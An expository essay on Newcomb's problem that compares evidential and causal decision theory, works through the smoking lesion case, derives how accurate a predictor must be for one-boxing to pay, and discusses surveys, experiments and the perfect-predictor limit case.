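# How the Form of the Correlation Between a Choice and a Prior State Affects Verdicts in Newcomb-like Problems

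## Newcomb's problem and two ways to score a choice

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent with given beliefs and desires ought to choose. William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, devised it around 1960, and the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969, in an essay called "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". The two principles are dominance (take the act that pays more whatever the facts are) and maximising expected payoff. Each principle is close to obvious on its own, but in Newcomb's problem they lead to opposite choices, and philosophers still disagree about which to follow.

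Many other cases share the structure of Newcomb's problem. In a Newcomb-like problem, the chooser's act is evidence about a prior state, which is an earlier fact that affects the payoff. On the usual description, the act does not cause that state.

### The set-up and the order of events

A chooser faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing), and keeps whatever is inside. A predictor with a strong record has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. The chooser knows all of this except the forecast. Nozick added that the opaque box is also empty if the predictor expects the chooser to decide by a random event, such as a coin toss. Schmidtz and Wright (2008) point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision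 Theory* that both boxes were opaque in his original version. Making one transparent simplifies the story without changing the problem.

| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Most of the difficulty lies in the timing, which Neal (2026) spells out in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. The predictor examines the chooser, perhaps looks into their history, makes the forecast, and fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. Nobody can alter the contents after that, and the chooser starts to deliberate only then, with ample time and with pencil and paper if that helps. Neal insists on this order because thinking done before the forecast might influence it, and the chooser's deliberation would then affect the money in the ordinary way.

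Nozick wrote only of "enormous confidence" in the predictor. Schmidtz and Wright specify 90 percent accuracy, but accuracy must be defined carefully. Suppose nine people in ten take both boxes and the predictor forecasts two boxes for everybody. He is right 90 percent of the time, yet his forecasts have no connection with what any particular person does, and every one-boxer finds an empty box. Isaac Levi raised a similar worry in 1975, that a high overall success rate does not fix the probabilities needed for the puzzle. The standard remedy is to define the accuracy, R, as the probability that the forecast is correct given the act chosen, and to assume that R is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. Neal adds that the chooser knows R and has no private information that would make the predictor more or less reliable in their own case.

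### Scoring by evidence and scoring by effects

An act's expected payoff is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Under both evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT), the chooser should take the act with the highest expected payoff, but the theories differ on which probabilities to use.

EDT uses conditional probabilities, in a framework that Richard Jeffrey published in 1965:

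V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

Here A is an act, S ranges over the possible states of the world, and u(A, S) is the value of doing A when S holds. P(S | A) is the probability of S on the supposition that the chooser does A. With R = 0.9, and with value simply equal to dollars, one-boxing scores

0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

and two-boxing scores

0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000.

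So EDT recommends one box, by a wide margin, and would go on doing so with a predictor only slightly better than a coin.

CDT has several formulations. David Lewis's, from 1981, is compact:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

Each K is what Lewis called a dependency hypothesis, a complete account of how the things the chooser cares about depend causally on what the chooser now does. In Newcomb's problem, the two that matter are that the million is in the box whatever the chooser does and that the box is empty whatever the chooser does. P(K) is the chooser's unconditional credence (degree of belief) in K, so it is the same for every act being compared. An older version, which Robert Stalnaker proposed in a letter to Lewis in 1972, instead uses the probability of the conditional "if I were to do A, S would obtain". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* treats the versions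 as equivalent in a case like this one.

Let p be the credence that the million is in the box. One-boxing scores p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing scores p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which simplifies to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing therefore scores $1,000 more, whatever the value of p.

| Credence that the million is there | CDT score, one box | CDT score, both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 |
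| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.1 | $100,000 | $101,000 |

EDT's figure of $900,000 for one-boxing comes from the top row of this table and its $101,000 for two-boxing from the bottom row, because under EDT the credence in the million depends on the act being considered. CDT compares acts only within a row. A causal decision theorist can accept that someone who expects to take both boxes should also expect the opaque one to be empty. Accepting this lowers p, which lowers the scores of both acts by the same amount.

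In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper set out the contrast between the theories and described the evidential score as a measure of an act's news value, which is how glad the chooser would be to learn that they had performed it. Learning that one is about to take a single box is good news, because it means the box very probably contains a million dollars. The two camps disagree about whether such news is a reason to act.

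### The dominance argument

The case for taking both boxes can be made without a formula. If the opaque box contains the million, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking only the opaque box yields $1,000,000. If the opaque box is empty, taking both yields $1,000 and taking only the opaque box yields nothing. Two-boxing therefore dominates, because the chooser gets $1,000 more in either case and cannot now change what is in the box.

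The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* strengthens the argument with a hypothetical friend who helped prepare the boxes, knows what is in the opaque one, and has agreed to signal which choice would leave the chooser richer. She will signal "both" whether or not the million is there. A chooser who would trust her signal can therefore take both boxes without seeing it, or without having such a friend at all.

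Dominance arguments can go badly wrong, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass an exam or fail it, so she had better not study. Her reasoning has the same form as the two-boxer's, and it is absurd because studying affects whether she passes. Dominance reasoning is reliable only when the states are independent of the acts, and this independence can be probabilistic or causal. A state is probabilistically independent of an act if its probability is the same whether or not the chooser performs the act, and causally independent if the act has no influence on it. The student's passing or failing is not independent of studying in either sense, while the contents of the opaque box are causally but not probabilistically independent of the choice.

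One-boxers can argue for this point by redrawing the table with the columns "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong" in place of "forecast one box" and "forecast two boxes".

| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither act dominates in the second table, and at R = 0.9 the left-hand column has a probability of 0.9 whichever act is chosen. Schmidtz and Wright compare the two tables and conclude that which one to use depends on causal structure. If the chooser has no influence on the forecast, one act really does dominate, and the second table hides this. If the chooser does influence it, using the first table is a million-dollar mistake.

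One-boxers also argue from results. The chooser wants money, and people who take one box mostly leave with a million, while people who take both mostly leave with a thousand. Causal decision theorists answer that the one-boxers were lucky to be offered better options. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares them to business-class passengers, who are richer on average than economy passengers, but not because of their tickets. A one-boxer will not find this comparison decisive. Someone who has already checked their bank balance gets little evidence of a coming fortune from buying a business-class ticket, but the Newcomb chooser cannot check the opaque box before choosing.

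### Correlation, causation and common cause

Nozick seriously considered the rule that dominance applies only when states are probabilistically independent of acts. He abandoned it because of cases in which an act and a state are correlated even though the act does not affect the state.

Two things correlate when learning about one changes the probability of the other. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, heads becomes more likely on the next toss, because the first toss is evidence about the coin even though it has no influence on the second. Causation is a stronger relation. One thing causes another, roughly, when intervening on the first would change the second. A falling barometer correlates with storms, but pushing the needle back up would not prevent one. Low air pressure produces both the reading and the storm. It is their common cause, a factor that influences two things and thereby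 makes them correlate, even if neither influences the other. Knowing the common cause can make the correlation disappear. Someone who already knows the air pressure learns nothing more about the storm from the barometer, and statisticians say that the pressure screens off the reading from the storm.

Nozick's own example concerned a man who does not know which of two men, S or T, is his father. S carried a gene that causes a fatal disease and also inclines people toward scholarship. T did not carry the gene. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he reasons that an academic career would show that he is S's son and likely to die young, so he takes up baseball. Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (*Scientific American*, March 1974) printed a letter in which Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The son's career is evidence about who his father is but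 cannot change that fact.

### The smoking lesion

The later literature mostly makes the same point with a different example, the smoking lesion problem. In it, smoking correlates strongly with lung cancer but does not cause it. Instead, a genetic lesion makes people inclined to smoke and separately makes them likely to develop the disease. The version on LessWrong, a discussion forum, states explicitly that the lesion screens off the correlation, so that smokers with the lesion get cancer no more often than abstainers with it, and the same holds among people without it. The chooser enjoys smoking but would much rather not have cancer, and must decide whether to smoke without knowing whether they carry the lesion.

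The biology is fictional, but the story has a precedent in a real hypothesis that a gene explained the link between cigarettes and cancer. The hypothesis is associated with the statistician R. A. Fisher, and tobacco companies welcomed it in the 1950s. In *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2007), Egan says the case against EDT rests on examples of this kind.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works through a numerical version of Fisher's story. Smoking without cancer is worth 1, abstaining without cancer 0, smoking with cancer −9 and abstaining with cancer −10, so smoking adds one unit whether or not cancer follows. The probability of cancer is 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given abstaining. The evidential score of smoking is then 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and that of abstaining is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2. EDT therefore recommends giving up a harmless pleasure, unless the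 chooser already has all the evidence that smoking would supply. Defenders of EDT argue in the "tickle defence" that a chooser who feels the urge to smoke does have this evidence. Under CDT, the chooser holds fixed a credence c in cancer. Smoking scores 1 − 10c and abstaining scores −10c, so smoking scores one unit higher at every value of c.

The extra unit corresponds to the $1,000, and freedom from cancer corresponds to the million. Schmidtz and Wright use the same two letters for the payoffs in both problems, and their table for Fisher's hypothesis matches the Newcomb table cell for cell. In both problems, the more enjoyable act is evidence of a bad prior state but does not cause it.

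Yet most people, it seems, would smoke in the lesion case. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses that case as a running example because it is relatively uncontroversial, and calls Newcomb's problem far more controversial. Nozick thought that everyone would agree about the would-be academic. These are the impressions of people who work on the subject, and a poll might find more dissent than they expect.

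Of the first 148 letters that *Scientific American* received from readers trying to resolve Newcomb's problem, 89 were for one box and 37 for both, according to Gardner's column. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 39.0 percent of 1,071 philosophers accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.2 percent accepted or leaned towards one, and 30.8 percent gave some other answer. Decision theorists were less divided. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a breakdown of the same survey, 73 percent of 48 decision theorists were for two boxes and 21 percent for one.

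Someone who smokes in the smoking case but takes one box in Newcomb's problem needs to explain why, since the payoffs have the same structure. Nozick thought dominance held in both cases, but he was careful about how much the parallel could prove. He wrote that whatever makes one case hard and the other easy might also be a reason to decide them differently, and that anyone who denies this has to explain the difference in difficulty some other way.

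The first of two obvious candidates for such a reason is the strength of the correlation. If a lesion raises the chance of cancer from 0.2 to 0.8, there are still many healthy smokers, whereas if a predictor has never made a mistake, there are no rich two-boxers. A person might smoke in the first case and take one box in the second for that reason alone.

The other is its source. If the predictor works from a scan of the chooser's brain, then an earlier brain state is a common cause of the forecast and the choice, much as the lesion is a common cause of cancer and smoking. But the lesion acts through a craving, while the scan may pick up everything that goes into the decision, including the chooser's thoughts about predictors and boxes. Other predictors might use statistics about people of the chooser's type, simulate the chooser, or share the chooser's decision procedure. A third theory,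 functional decision theory (FDT), relies on this last kind of link.

Some evidence suggests that beliefs about the source affect what people choose. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two studies of lay people, in which a majority chose one box in the first study and two boxes in the second. The paper's explanation is that the second study did more to rule out backwards causation, in which a choice affects an earlier forecast. Comparing two separate studies is a weak test of that explanation, but the explanation fits the earlier experiments that the paper reviews. In a 1979 experiment, when participants may well have thought that their choice affected the forecast, 17 of 19 took one box. In 1992 Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky replaced the mysterious predictor with a computer program working from a database, and the share taking one box fell to 65 percent of 40 participants.

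## How accurate an imperfect predictor must be

With a predictor who is right nine times in ten, EDT puts one-boxing ahead by $799,000. A much worse predictor would also do. To find the minimum, let M be the prize in the opaque box and K the sure money in the transparent one. One-boxing scores R × M. Two-boxing yields K in every case, and M as well whenever the predictor has made a mistake, so it scores (1 − R) × M + K. EDT therefore recommends one box when

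R × M > (1 − R) × M + K

Collecting the M terms gives (2R − 1) × M > K, and solving for R gives

R > 1/2 + K/(2M)

With the usual prizes, the threshold is 0.5005. A predictor who is right 51 percent of the time easily exceeds it, since one-boxing then has an expected payoff of $510,000 and two-boxing $491,000. The threshold rises as the prizes get closer together.

| M divided by K | EDT recommends one box when R exceeds |
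|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5005 |
| 100 | 0.505 |
| 10 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 (so never) |

Neal notes that some writers use a ratio of 100 or 10, perhaps because this makes it easier to believe that the value of money is proportional to its amount. Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román (2024), in *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems*, consider a case with prizes of $10 and $1 and a predictor who is right 80 percent of the time. The expected payoff is $8 for one-boxing and $3 for two-boxing. They remark that one-boxing makes less sense here than with a perfect predictor. The gap between the payoffs shrinks from $9 to $5, but EDT recommends one-boxing in both cases.

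The same numbers fit the smoking example in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, where the probability of cancer was 0.8 for smokers and 0.2 for abstainers. Subtracting 10 from every payoff in the $10 and $1 problem gives exactly that example. EDT doesn't support smoking in the lesion case but taking one box in Newcomb's problem on the grounds that the correlation is weaker in the lesion case. A correlation of 0.8 is far above the 0.55 that these payoffs require.

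### Unequal accuracies, and why CDT ignores them

A predictor may be better at spotting one kind of chooser than the other. Let r1 be the probability that the forecast is right given one-boxing, and r2 the probability that it is right given two-boxing. One-boxing scores r1 × M and two-boxing scores (1 − r2) × M + K, so EDT recommends one box when

r1 + r2 > 1 + K/M

The condition is easier to understand when written as r1 − (1 − r2) > K/M, where the left-hand side is the probability of the million given one-boxing minus its probability given two-boxing. EDT recommends one-boxing when this difference is more than 0.001. The condition can hold even if the predictor is wrong about most one-boxers. With r1 = 0.3 and r2 = 0.9, one-boxing has an expected value of $300,000 and two-boxing $101,000.

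If a predictor forecasts one-boxing with the same probability s for everyone, without looking at the chooser, then r1 = s and r2 = 1 − s, so r1 + r2 = 1. Therefore r1 + r2 − 1 is a fair measure of a predictor's skill at telling people apart, and the condition for one-boxing is that this skill exceeds K/M. When both accuracies equal R, the skill is 2R − 1.

R does not affect CDT's recommendation. It can change only the chooser's credence that the million is in the box, and two-boxing scores K more than one-boxing whatever that credence is. Suppose a chooser thinks there is a 10 percent chance that they will take one box. With R = 0.9, their credence in the million should be 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and the CDT scores are $180,000 for one box and $181,000 for both. With R = 0.99, the credence falls to 0.108 and the scores to $108,000 and $109,000. The better predictor lowers both scores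 for this chooser, but two-boxing still scores $1,000 more.

### A good record with no skill

If 99 percent of people take both boxes, a predictor who forecasts two boxes for everybody will be right 99 percent of the time. But this predictor has no skill in telling one-boxers from two-boxers, being wrong about every one-boxer (r1 = 0) and right about every two-boxer (r2 = 1). One-boxers get nothing and two-boxers get $1,000, so EDT recommends two boxes here as well.

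According to Neal, Levi concluded in *Newcomb's many problems* (1978, first published in 1975) that the problem has no determinate solution, because a predictor's record can differ from its skill. The arithmetic supports Levi. If f is the share of people who take one box, and r1 and r2 are the predictor's accuracy for one-boxers and two-boxers, overall accuracy is f × r1 + (1 − f) × r2, and many pairs of r1 and r2 give the same total. With f at 1 percent, a predictor with r1 = r2 = 0.99 has the same 99 percent record as one who always forecasts two boxes, but with the first predictor, the expected payoff is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

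But the ambiguity is serious only when nearly everyone makes the same choice. If people split evenly, r1 + r2 is twice the overall accuracy, however the errors are divided between the two groups. Among philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey who chose either one box or two, about 44 percent chose one. With that split, an overall accuracy of 90 percent guarantees that r1 + r2 is at least 1.77, far above 1.001. Defining accuracy given the act therefore doesn't weaken the puzzle, and it fits Neal's view that the puzzle concerns the predictor's skill and not the popularity of each choice.

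### Wolpert and Benford's two games

*What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) makes a more ambitious version of the complaint. It argues that the story leaves out more than the predictor's accuracy and describes two incompatible games, each with its own correct answer. Benford, a physicist, had published papers with Newcomb and often discussed the puzzle with him. Newcomb said he would take only the opaque box, since there was no point in fighting a God-like being, but he did not insist that the predictor be perfect.

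Their argument starts from the joint probability of the choice and the forecast, which probability theory allows anyone to break up in two ways:

P(choice, forecast) = P(forecast | choice) × P(choice)

P(choice, forecast) = P(choice | forecast) × P(forecast)

The two lines are algebraically equivalent, but the games differ in who controls which factor. A reasoner called Fearful uses the top line and thinks the predictor sets P(forecast | choice), which is the accuracy, while the chooser sets P(choice). If the accuracy is high, Fearful's best strategy is to take one box with probability 1. A reasoner called Realist uses the bottom line and thinks the predictor sets P(forecast), while the chooser sets P(choice | forecast) and can make it the same for every forecast. Realist's best strategy is to take both boxes, which adds $1,000 for any value of P(forecast).

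A chooser cannot play both games at once. Suppose the predictor is right with probability R whichever act the chooser takes, and the chooser takes one box with probability z, strictly between 0 and 1. After a forecast of one box, the odds of one-boxing against two-boxing are R × z to (1 − R) × (1 − z). After a forecast of two boxes, they are (1 − R) × z to R × (1 − z). Realist's freedom requires these odds to be equal, which happens only when R is 1/2. With R = 0.9 and z = 0.5, they are 9 to 1 and 1 to 9. So a chooser who grants that the predictor beats chance, and who is not already certain of their own choice, cannot also hold that the choice is statistically independent of the forecast.

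The two games clash at every predictor accuracy R above 1/2, and Wolpert and Benford infer from this that accuracy is irrelevant to the paradox. But Fearful's best choice still depends on R. At R = 0.5003, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $500,300 and two-boxing $500,700, so Fearful should take both boxes, as Realist does, even though the two are still playing incompatible games.

Neal replies that Realist's game is not a reading of Newcomb's problem, because the problem requires a predictor with some skill, and a predictor whose forecast is probabilistically independent of the choice has none. Two-boxers also don't need to assume independence, because CDT evaluates acts using unconditional credences. A causal decision theorist can agree with Fearful about every joint probability and still take both boxes.

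Neal's reply succeeds against the claim that two-boxers must be playing Realist's game. Some two-boxers do say that free will makes their choice independent of the forecast, and the proof is a good answer to them. But Lewis and other causal decision theorists accept that the correlation is real and say it gives no reason to act. Wolpert and Benford have little answer to this, because they deliberately avoid the notion of causation. They count it as a merit that time plays no part in their analysis, so that nothing changes if the predictor acts after the choice or simply watches it being made. For CDT the order matters, because a choice made before the box is filled can affect what goes into it. CDT would then recommend one box at the same threshold as EDT.

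### Whose probability counts

"R = 0.9" is ambiguous even when it applies to each act separately. It may be a frequency that an outside observer has recorded over many rounds, or the chooser's own credence that the forecast is right, given the act and everything else the chooser knows. EDT uses the chooser's credence. Neal makes the two into separate conditions on a proper Newcomb problem, and Sjölander builds the same separation into his definition of EDT. His agents each maximise expected payoff according to their own subjective model of the population, so two followers of EDT in the same population can choose differently.

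Neal gives an example in which the observed frequency of correct forecasts differs from a chooser's credence that the forecast is correct. Everyone chooses at random, half of them taking one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor always knows which group a person is in but cannot foresee their random draw, so it forecasts one box for everyone in the first group and two boxes for everyone in the second. The forecasts are right 80 percent of the time, for one-boxers and two-boxers alike. But a chooser who has settled on a probability of 0.8 can work out that the forecast was one box. For this person the forecast is certainly right if they take one box and certainly wrong if they take both, so r1 = 1 and r2 = 0, and the predictor's skill is zero. EDT then compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and recommends both boxes, despite the observed accuracy of 0.8.

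Nozick's rule that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises would exclude this case. Neal finds the rule unmotivated and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone who used logarithms while deliberating. His own condition, that the chooser has no private information about how predictable they are, is more general. It must hold for everything the chooser knows, including that they live in Paris, have a headache, hated a course in decision theory or initially lean towards taking one box.

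People may find it hard to meet this condition when R is only moderately high. If the predictor is right about 90 percent of people, a chooser can suspect that some unusual trait puts them in the other 10 percent. As Neal says, it is harder for a chooser to believe they are in such a small minority when the predictor is right about 99.99 percent of people.

How much does such a suspicion matter to EDT? With the usual prizes, surprisingly little. Say that the predictor has R = 0.9 for ordinary people, a skill of 0.8, and is no better than a coin for exceptional ones. A chooser whose credence in being ordinary is w faces an effective skill of 0.8 × w, and EDT recommends one box if this exceeds 0.001. The chooser would have to be at least 99.875 percent sure of being exceptional before EDT stopped recommending one box. With prizes of $10 and $1 the figure drops to 87.5 percent. (The calculation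 assumes that the choice is not itself evidence of being exceptional. Someone who thinks that only very odd people take one box would have to adjust it.)

### What a track record can support

In practice, a chooser would probably judge the predictor's accuracy from its record. In the LessWrong essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, the predictor has been right on each of 100 observed occasions. The chance of guessing 100 choices correctly by tossing a fair coin is about 1 in 10^30, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

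A shorter record is weaker evidence of skill. A guesser gets ten out of ten right about once in 1,024 attempts, which is impressive if only one person has tried, but not if thousands have and the chooser hears only about the winner. If one would-be predictor in a million never errs and the rest toss coins, then among those with ten correct forecasts there are about 977 lucky guessers for every genuine predictor, and the chooser's credence in genuine skill should be roughly 0.00102. This is just above EDT's threshold of 0.001, so EDT recommends taking one box, with an expected advantage of about $20.

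A two-boxer may well count it against EDT that the chooser gives up $1,000 while almost 99.9 percent sure that the forecast was a coin toss. The one-boxer can answer that $1,000 is a fair price for an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000,000, and that paying it is no stranger than buying a ticket in an honest lottery. But buying a lottery ticket causes the buyer to have a chance of winning, and the two-boxer denies that one-boxing does. So the disagreement is the same as it was at R = 0.9.

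The composition of the record is a bigger worry than its length. If all 100 observed choosers took both boxes, a perfect score is evidence about r2 but almost none about r1, because a predictor who forecasts two boxes for everybody would have the same record. If w is the chooser's credence that the predictor would also have recognised a one-boxer, the expected payoff is w × $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. EDT therefore still recommends one-boxing if w exceeds 0.001, that is, unless the chooser is nearly certain that the predictor would have missed a one-boxer.

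The people in the record should also resemble the chooser in how they decided. Neal requires that the participants include people inclined to think carefully. A record of people who chose on impulse would be weak evidence about someone who has spent an hour on the problem, since an easily predicted impulse may have little to do with the choice a person makes after an hour of thought.

### Shafir and Tversky's experiment

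The experiment with a computer program as predictor comes from *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), in which Shafir and Tversky gave participants a track record of the right form, with a separate rate for each act. Participants could take only a box that might hold 250 points, or take both that box and a second one that certainly held 20 points. Shafir and Tversky told them that 92 percent of the people who took only the uncertain box had found the 250 points in it, compared with 17 percent of those who took both.

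In the notation above, r1 is 0.92 and r2 is 0.83. Under EDT, the expected score is 0.92 × 250 = 230 points for one-boxing and 0.17 × 250 + 20 = 62.5 points for two-boxing. The sum r1 + r2 is 1.75, which is above the 1.08 needed for EDT to favor one-boxing with these prizes. Under CDT, two-boxing is better by 20 points, whatever the values of r1 and r2. Of the 40 participants, 26 (65 percent) took one box and 14 took both.

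Shafir and Tversky thought that the 26 had no good reason for their choice, since the program had already made its forecast. As *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* recounts, they attributed the choice to quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if they could influence an outcome without believing that they can. This explanation assumes that two-boxing is correct. An evidential decision theorist would use the stated rates to calculate an expected payoff of 230 for one-boxing and 62.5 for two-boxing, and would take one box without any quasi-magical thinking. The choices alone don't show whether a participant reasoned this way or half-believed that they could influence the past.

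The 14 two-boxers may have been following EDT but doubted that the rates applied to them, since the program was fictitious and they could not check its record. But someone following EDT who gave the rates even an 11 percent chance of applying, and otherwise assumed the program had no skill, would still take one box. Extreme doubt could explain a few of the 14, but it seems more likely that most of them noticed that taking both boxes would earn them 20 more points whatever the program had predicted.

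The sample was only forty people, so a standard 95 percent interval for the share of one-boxers runs from about 50 to 80 percent. Participants played for points, and the prize ratio was 12.5 instead of 1,000. The most important limitation for the question of accuracy is that everyone saw the same pair of rates. The result shows that a majority will take one box at a stated accuracy of roughly 0.9, but not whether the accuracy was their reason or how many would have switched to two boxes at 0.6.

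### Nozick's guess about 0.6

In his 1969 essay, Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes if the predictor were only 60 percent accurate, and he thought it "crucial that the predictor is almost certain to be correct". Neal, who like Nozick favours taking both boxes, believes Nozick was wrong about how people behave and that many would take only one box at 60 percent. He points out that philosophers routinely discuss the puzzle with a predictor of 90 or 95 percent accuracy and evidently expect one-boxing to remain appealing. He adds that a popular argument for one-boxing, that one-boxers get a better average return, works just as well at 51 percent.

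Neal has no survey to back his guess, and Nozick had none either. An experimenter could settle the matter by giving different groups the same story and prizes and varying only the stated accuracy, for example 0.51, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99. Comparing the existing polls would not settle it, because they differ in who took part, how the story explained the forecast, and whether people had read the arguments beforehand.

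If Nozick was right about people's behaviour, it would be hard to explain by any weighing of expected payoffs. At R = 0.6, EDT scores one-boxing at $600,000 and two-boxing at $401,000. Diminishing returns to money do not close this gap. Even if $1,001,000 is worth no more than $1,000,000, one-boxing still scores higher at 0.6 for anyone who values the million at more than three times the thousand. Uncertainty about which theory is correct does not do much to explain the behaviour either. If a chooser gives EDT's scores a weight e and CDT's scores the remaining weight, a kind of compromise that Nozick proposed in 1993, the threshold for one-boxing becomes 1/2 + K/(2eM). With the usual prizes, e would have to be as low as half a percent to raise the threshold to 0.6.

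Someone who takes one box at 0.99 and both at 0.6 must therefore be responding to something other than these scores, probably the feeling that at 0.99 the outcome is practically settled. That feeling has no special role in EDT. One-boxing's score minus two-boxing's is (2R − 1) × M − K, which is linear in R, so raising R from 0.60 to 0.61 adds $20,000 in favour of one-boxing, as does raising it from 0.98 to 0.99.

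## Whether a perfect correlation changes the answer

The last step, from 0.99 to 1, also adds only $20,000, yet many people see a perfect predictor as a different problem. Leslie (1991) describes a widely held view that one-boxing is the only rational policy once the chooser knows that the predictor never errs. Someone who holds this view can still recommend taking both boxes when the predictor occasionally errs.

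### Two outcomes that never happen

The intuition comes from the payoff table. If the forecast always matches the choice, the $1,001,000 and $0 payoffs never occur. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* labels two of the four cells "Impossible" in its table for this version, which philosophers call the limit case.

| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
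| Take one box | $1,000,000 | never happens |
| Take both boxes | never happens | $1,000 |

The dominance argument compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 in the left-hand column, and $1,000 with $0 in the right-hand column. At R = 1, each comparison includes an amount that no chooser receives. If those amounts are removed, the choice seems to be between $1,000,000 and $1,000.

At R = 1, one-boxers can even claim dominance for their own side by using a table that Schmidtz and Wright discuss, with the columns "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". The second column has zero probability, and in the first column one-boxing pays $999,000 more than two-boxing. A causal decision theorist will reply that whether the predictor is right is not independent of the choice. If the predictor has already forecast one box, taking both boxes would make the forecast wrong.

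Robert Heppe, one of the readers whose letters Nozick discussed in Gardner's column, thought Newcomb's problem had the same structure as a game in which the human moves first and openly. When the correlation is perfect, the two games have the same payoffs, since a player who takes one box gets $1 million and a player who takes both gets $1,000. But the games differ in what a player could have done. A player who moves first cannot add $1,000 to a million that is already in the box, because the box is still empty when they choose.

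Leslie defends a stronger claim by imagining a universe with two matching halves, where a perfect double in the other half does whatever he does. If he wants a bird killed in the other half, he need only kill the matching bird in his own half with a stone. He calls this "quasi-causing" the second death. He concedes that it is not real causation but thinks it is just as good for making sure that things get done. By the same reasoning, someone facing a perfect predictor makes sure of getting the million by taking only one box.

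But "making sure" of something can mean becoming certain of it or causing it. Anyone who sees the needle of a perfectly reliable barometer fall can be sure of rain, but pushing the needle down would not cause rain. The one-boxer can fairly reply that pushing the needle would make the barometer unreliable, whereas no way of choosing makes a perfect predictor unreliable. So the barometer shows only that some perfect correlations are useless as means, and the two sides still disagree about whether the correlation between choice and prediction is one of them.

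### CDT's scores at R = 1

If the chooser is undecided and gives each forecast a credence of 0.5, one-boxing has an expected value of $500,000 under CDT and two-boxing has $501,000, the same as with an imperfect predictor. A perfect correlation (R = 1) only requires the chooser's credence that the million is there to equal their credence that they will take one box.

In the limit case, the undecided chooser is certain that taking both boxes will bring in exactly $1,000, yet CDT gives that act a score of $501,000. Causal decision theorists use these scores only to rank the acts, not to forecast winnings, so the mismatch doesn't matter. Nozick made a related point about readers who thought that two-boxers were trying to outwit the predictor. In his comments for Gardner's column, he said that two-boxers expect to end up with only $1,000 and take both boxes anyway.

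Ordinary decisions constantly depend on outcomes that never happen, although it may still seem wrong to let amounts that nobody ever receives affect the ranking. A driver who is certain she will stop at a red light can be equally certain that there will be no crash, yet she stops because driving on would cause one. The one-boxer can reply that the driver does expect a crash on the supposition that she drives on, whereas the Newcomb chooser, on the supposition that they take both boxes, is still certain of not getting $1,001,000.

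CDT therefore needs two kinds of supposition. A chooser can suppose that they will in fact take both boxes and work out what else must then be true, or they can suppose that they take both while whatever is already in the box stays there. With R below 1, the two kinds give different probabilities to the same outcomes. At R = 1, the second kind gives positive probability to outcomes that the first excludes. That difference is real, but it is the end point of a gradual change, and a two-boxer who accepted the second kind at R = 0.99 has no new reason to abandon it at R = 1.

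Another way to test CDT's verdict is to ask whether the choice is ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best to someone who has just settled on it. John Martin Fischer's *Critical Notice of Jordan Howard Sobel Puzzles for the Will* discusses this idea in a review of the decision theorist's book. Sobel considers people who are sure, or nearly sure, that someone has already predicted what they are about to do. In his Samarra Problem, named after the old tale of a man who flees to Samarra and meets Death there, no choice is ratifiable. Sobel thinks Newcomb's problem, by contrast, has a rational solution.

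When the correlation is perfect (R = 1), a chooser who has decided to take both boxes is certain that the opaque box is empty. Taking both would yield $1,000 and taking only the opaque box would yield nothing, so causal decision theory (CDT) supports the decision. A chooser who has decided to take only the opaque box is certain that it contains the million. Taking it alone would yield $1,000,000 and taking both would yield $1,001,000, so CDT favors switching to both. One-boxers will correctly object that this test assumes CDT, since it holds the contents of the box fixed while comparing the acts. But the test does show that CDT gives a stable answer even at R = 1.

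### What Nozick said about the limit

The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* attributes to Nozick the view that one should take a single box only in the limit case. In the passage of his 1969 essay where he gives his verdict, Nozick makes different exceptions. He says there is no problem if the choice causes the earlier forecast by backwards causation, or if the predictor looks into the future and sees the choice. In either case, the chooser should take only the opaque box. He then sets both possibilities aside, supposes that the predictor examines the chooser beforehand and applies a theory, and says that one should take both boxes.

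The exceptions therefore concern how the predictor gets the forecast. Nozick says only that the predictor who sees the future is no more likely to be wrong than a bystander watching the choice. Bystanders sometimes misread what they see, so this predictor need not be perfect.

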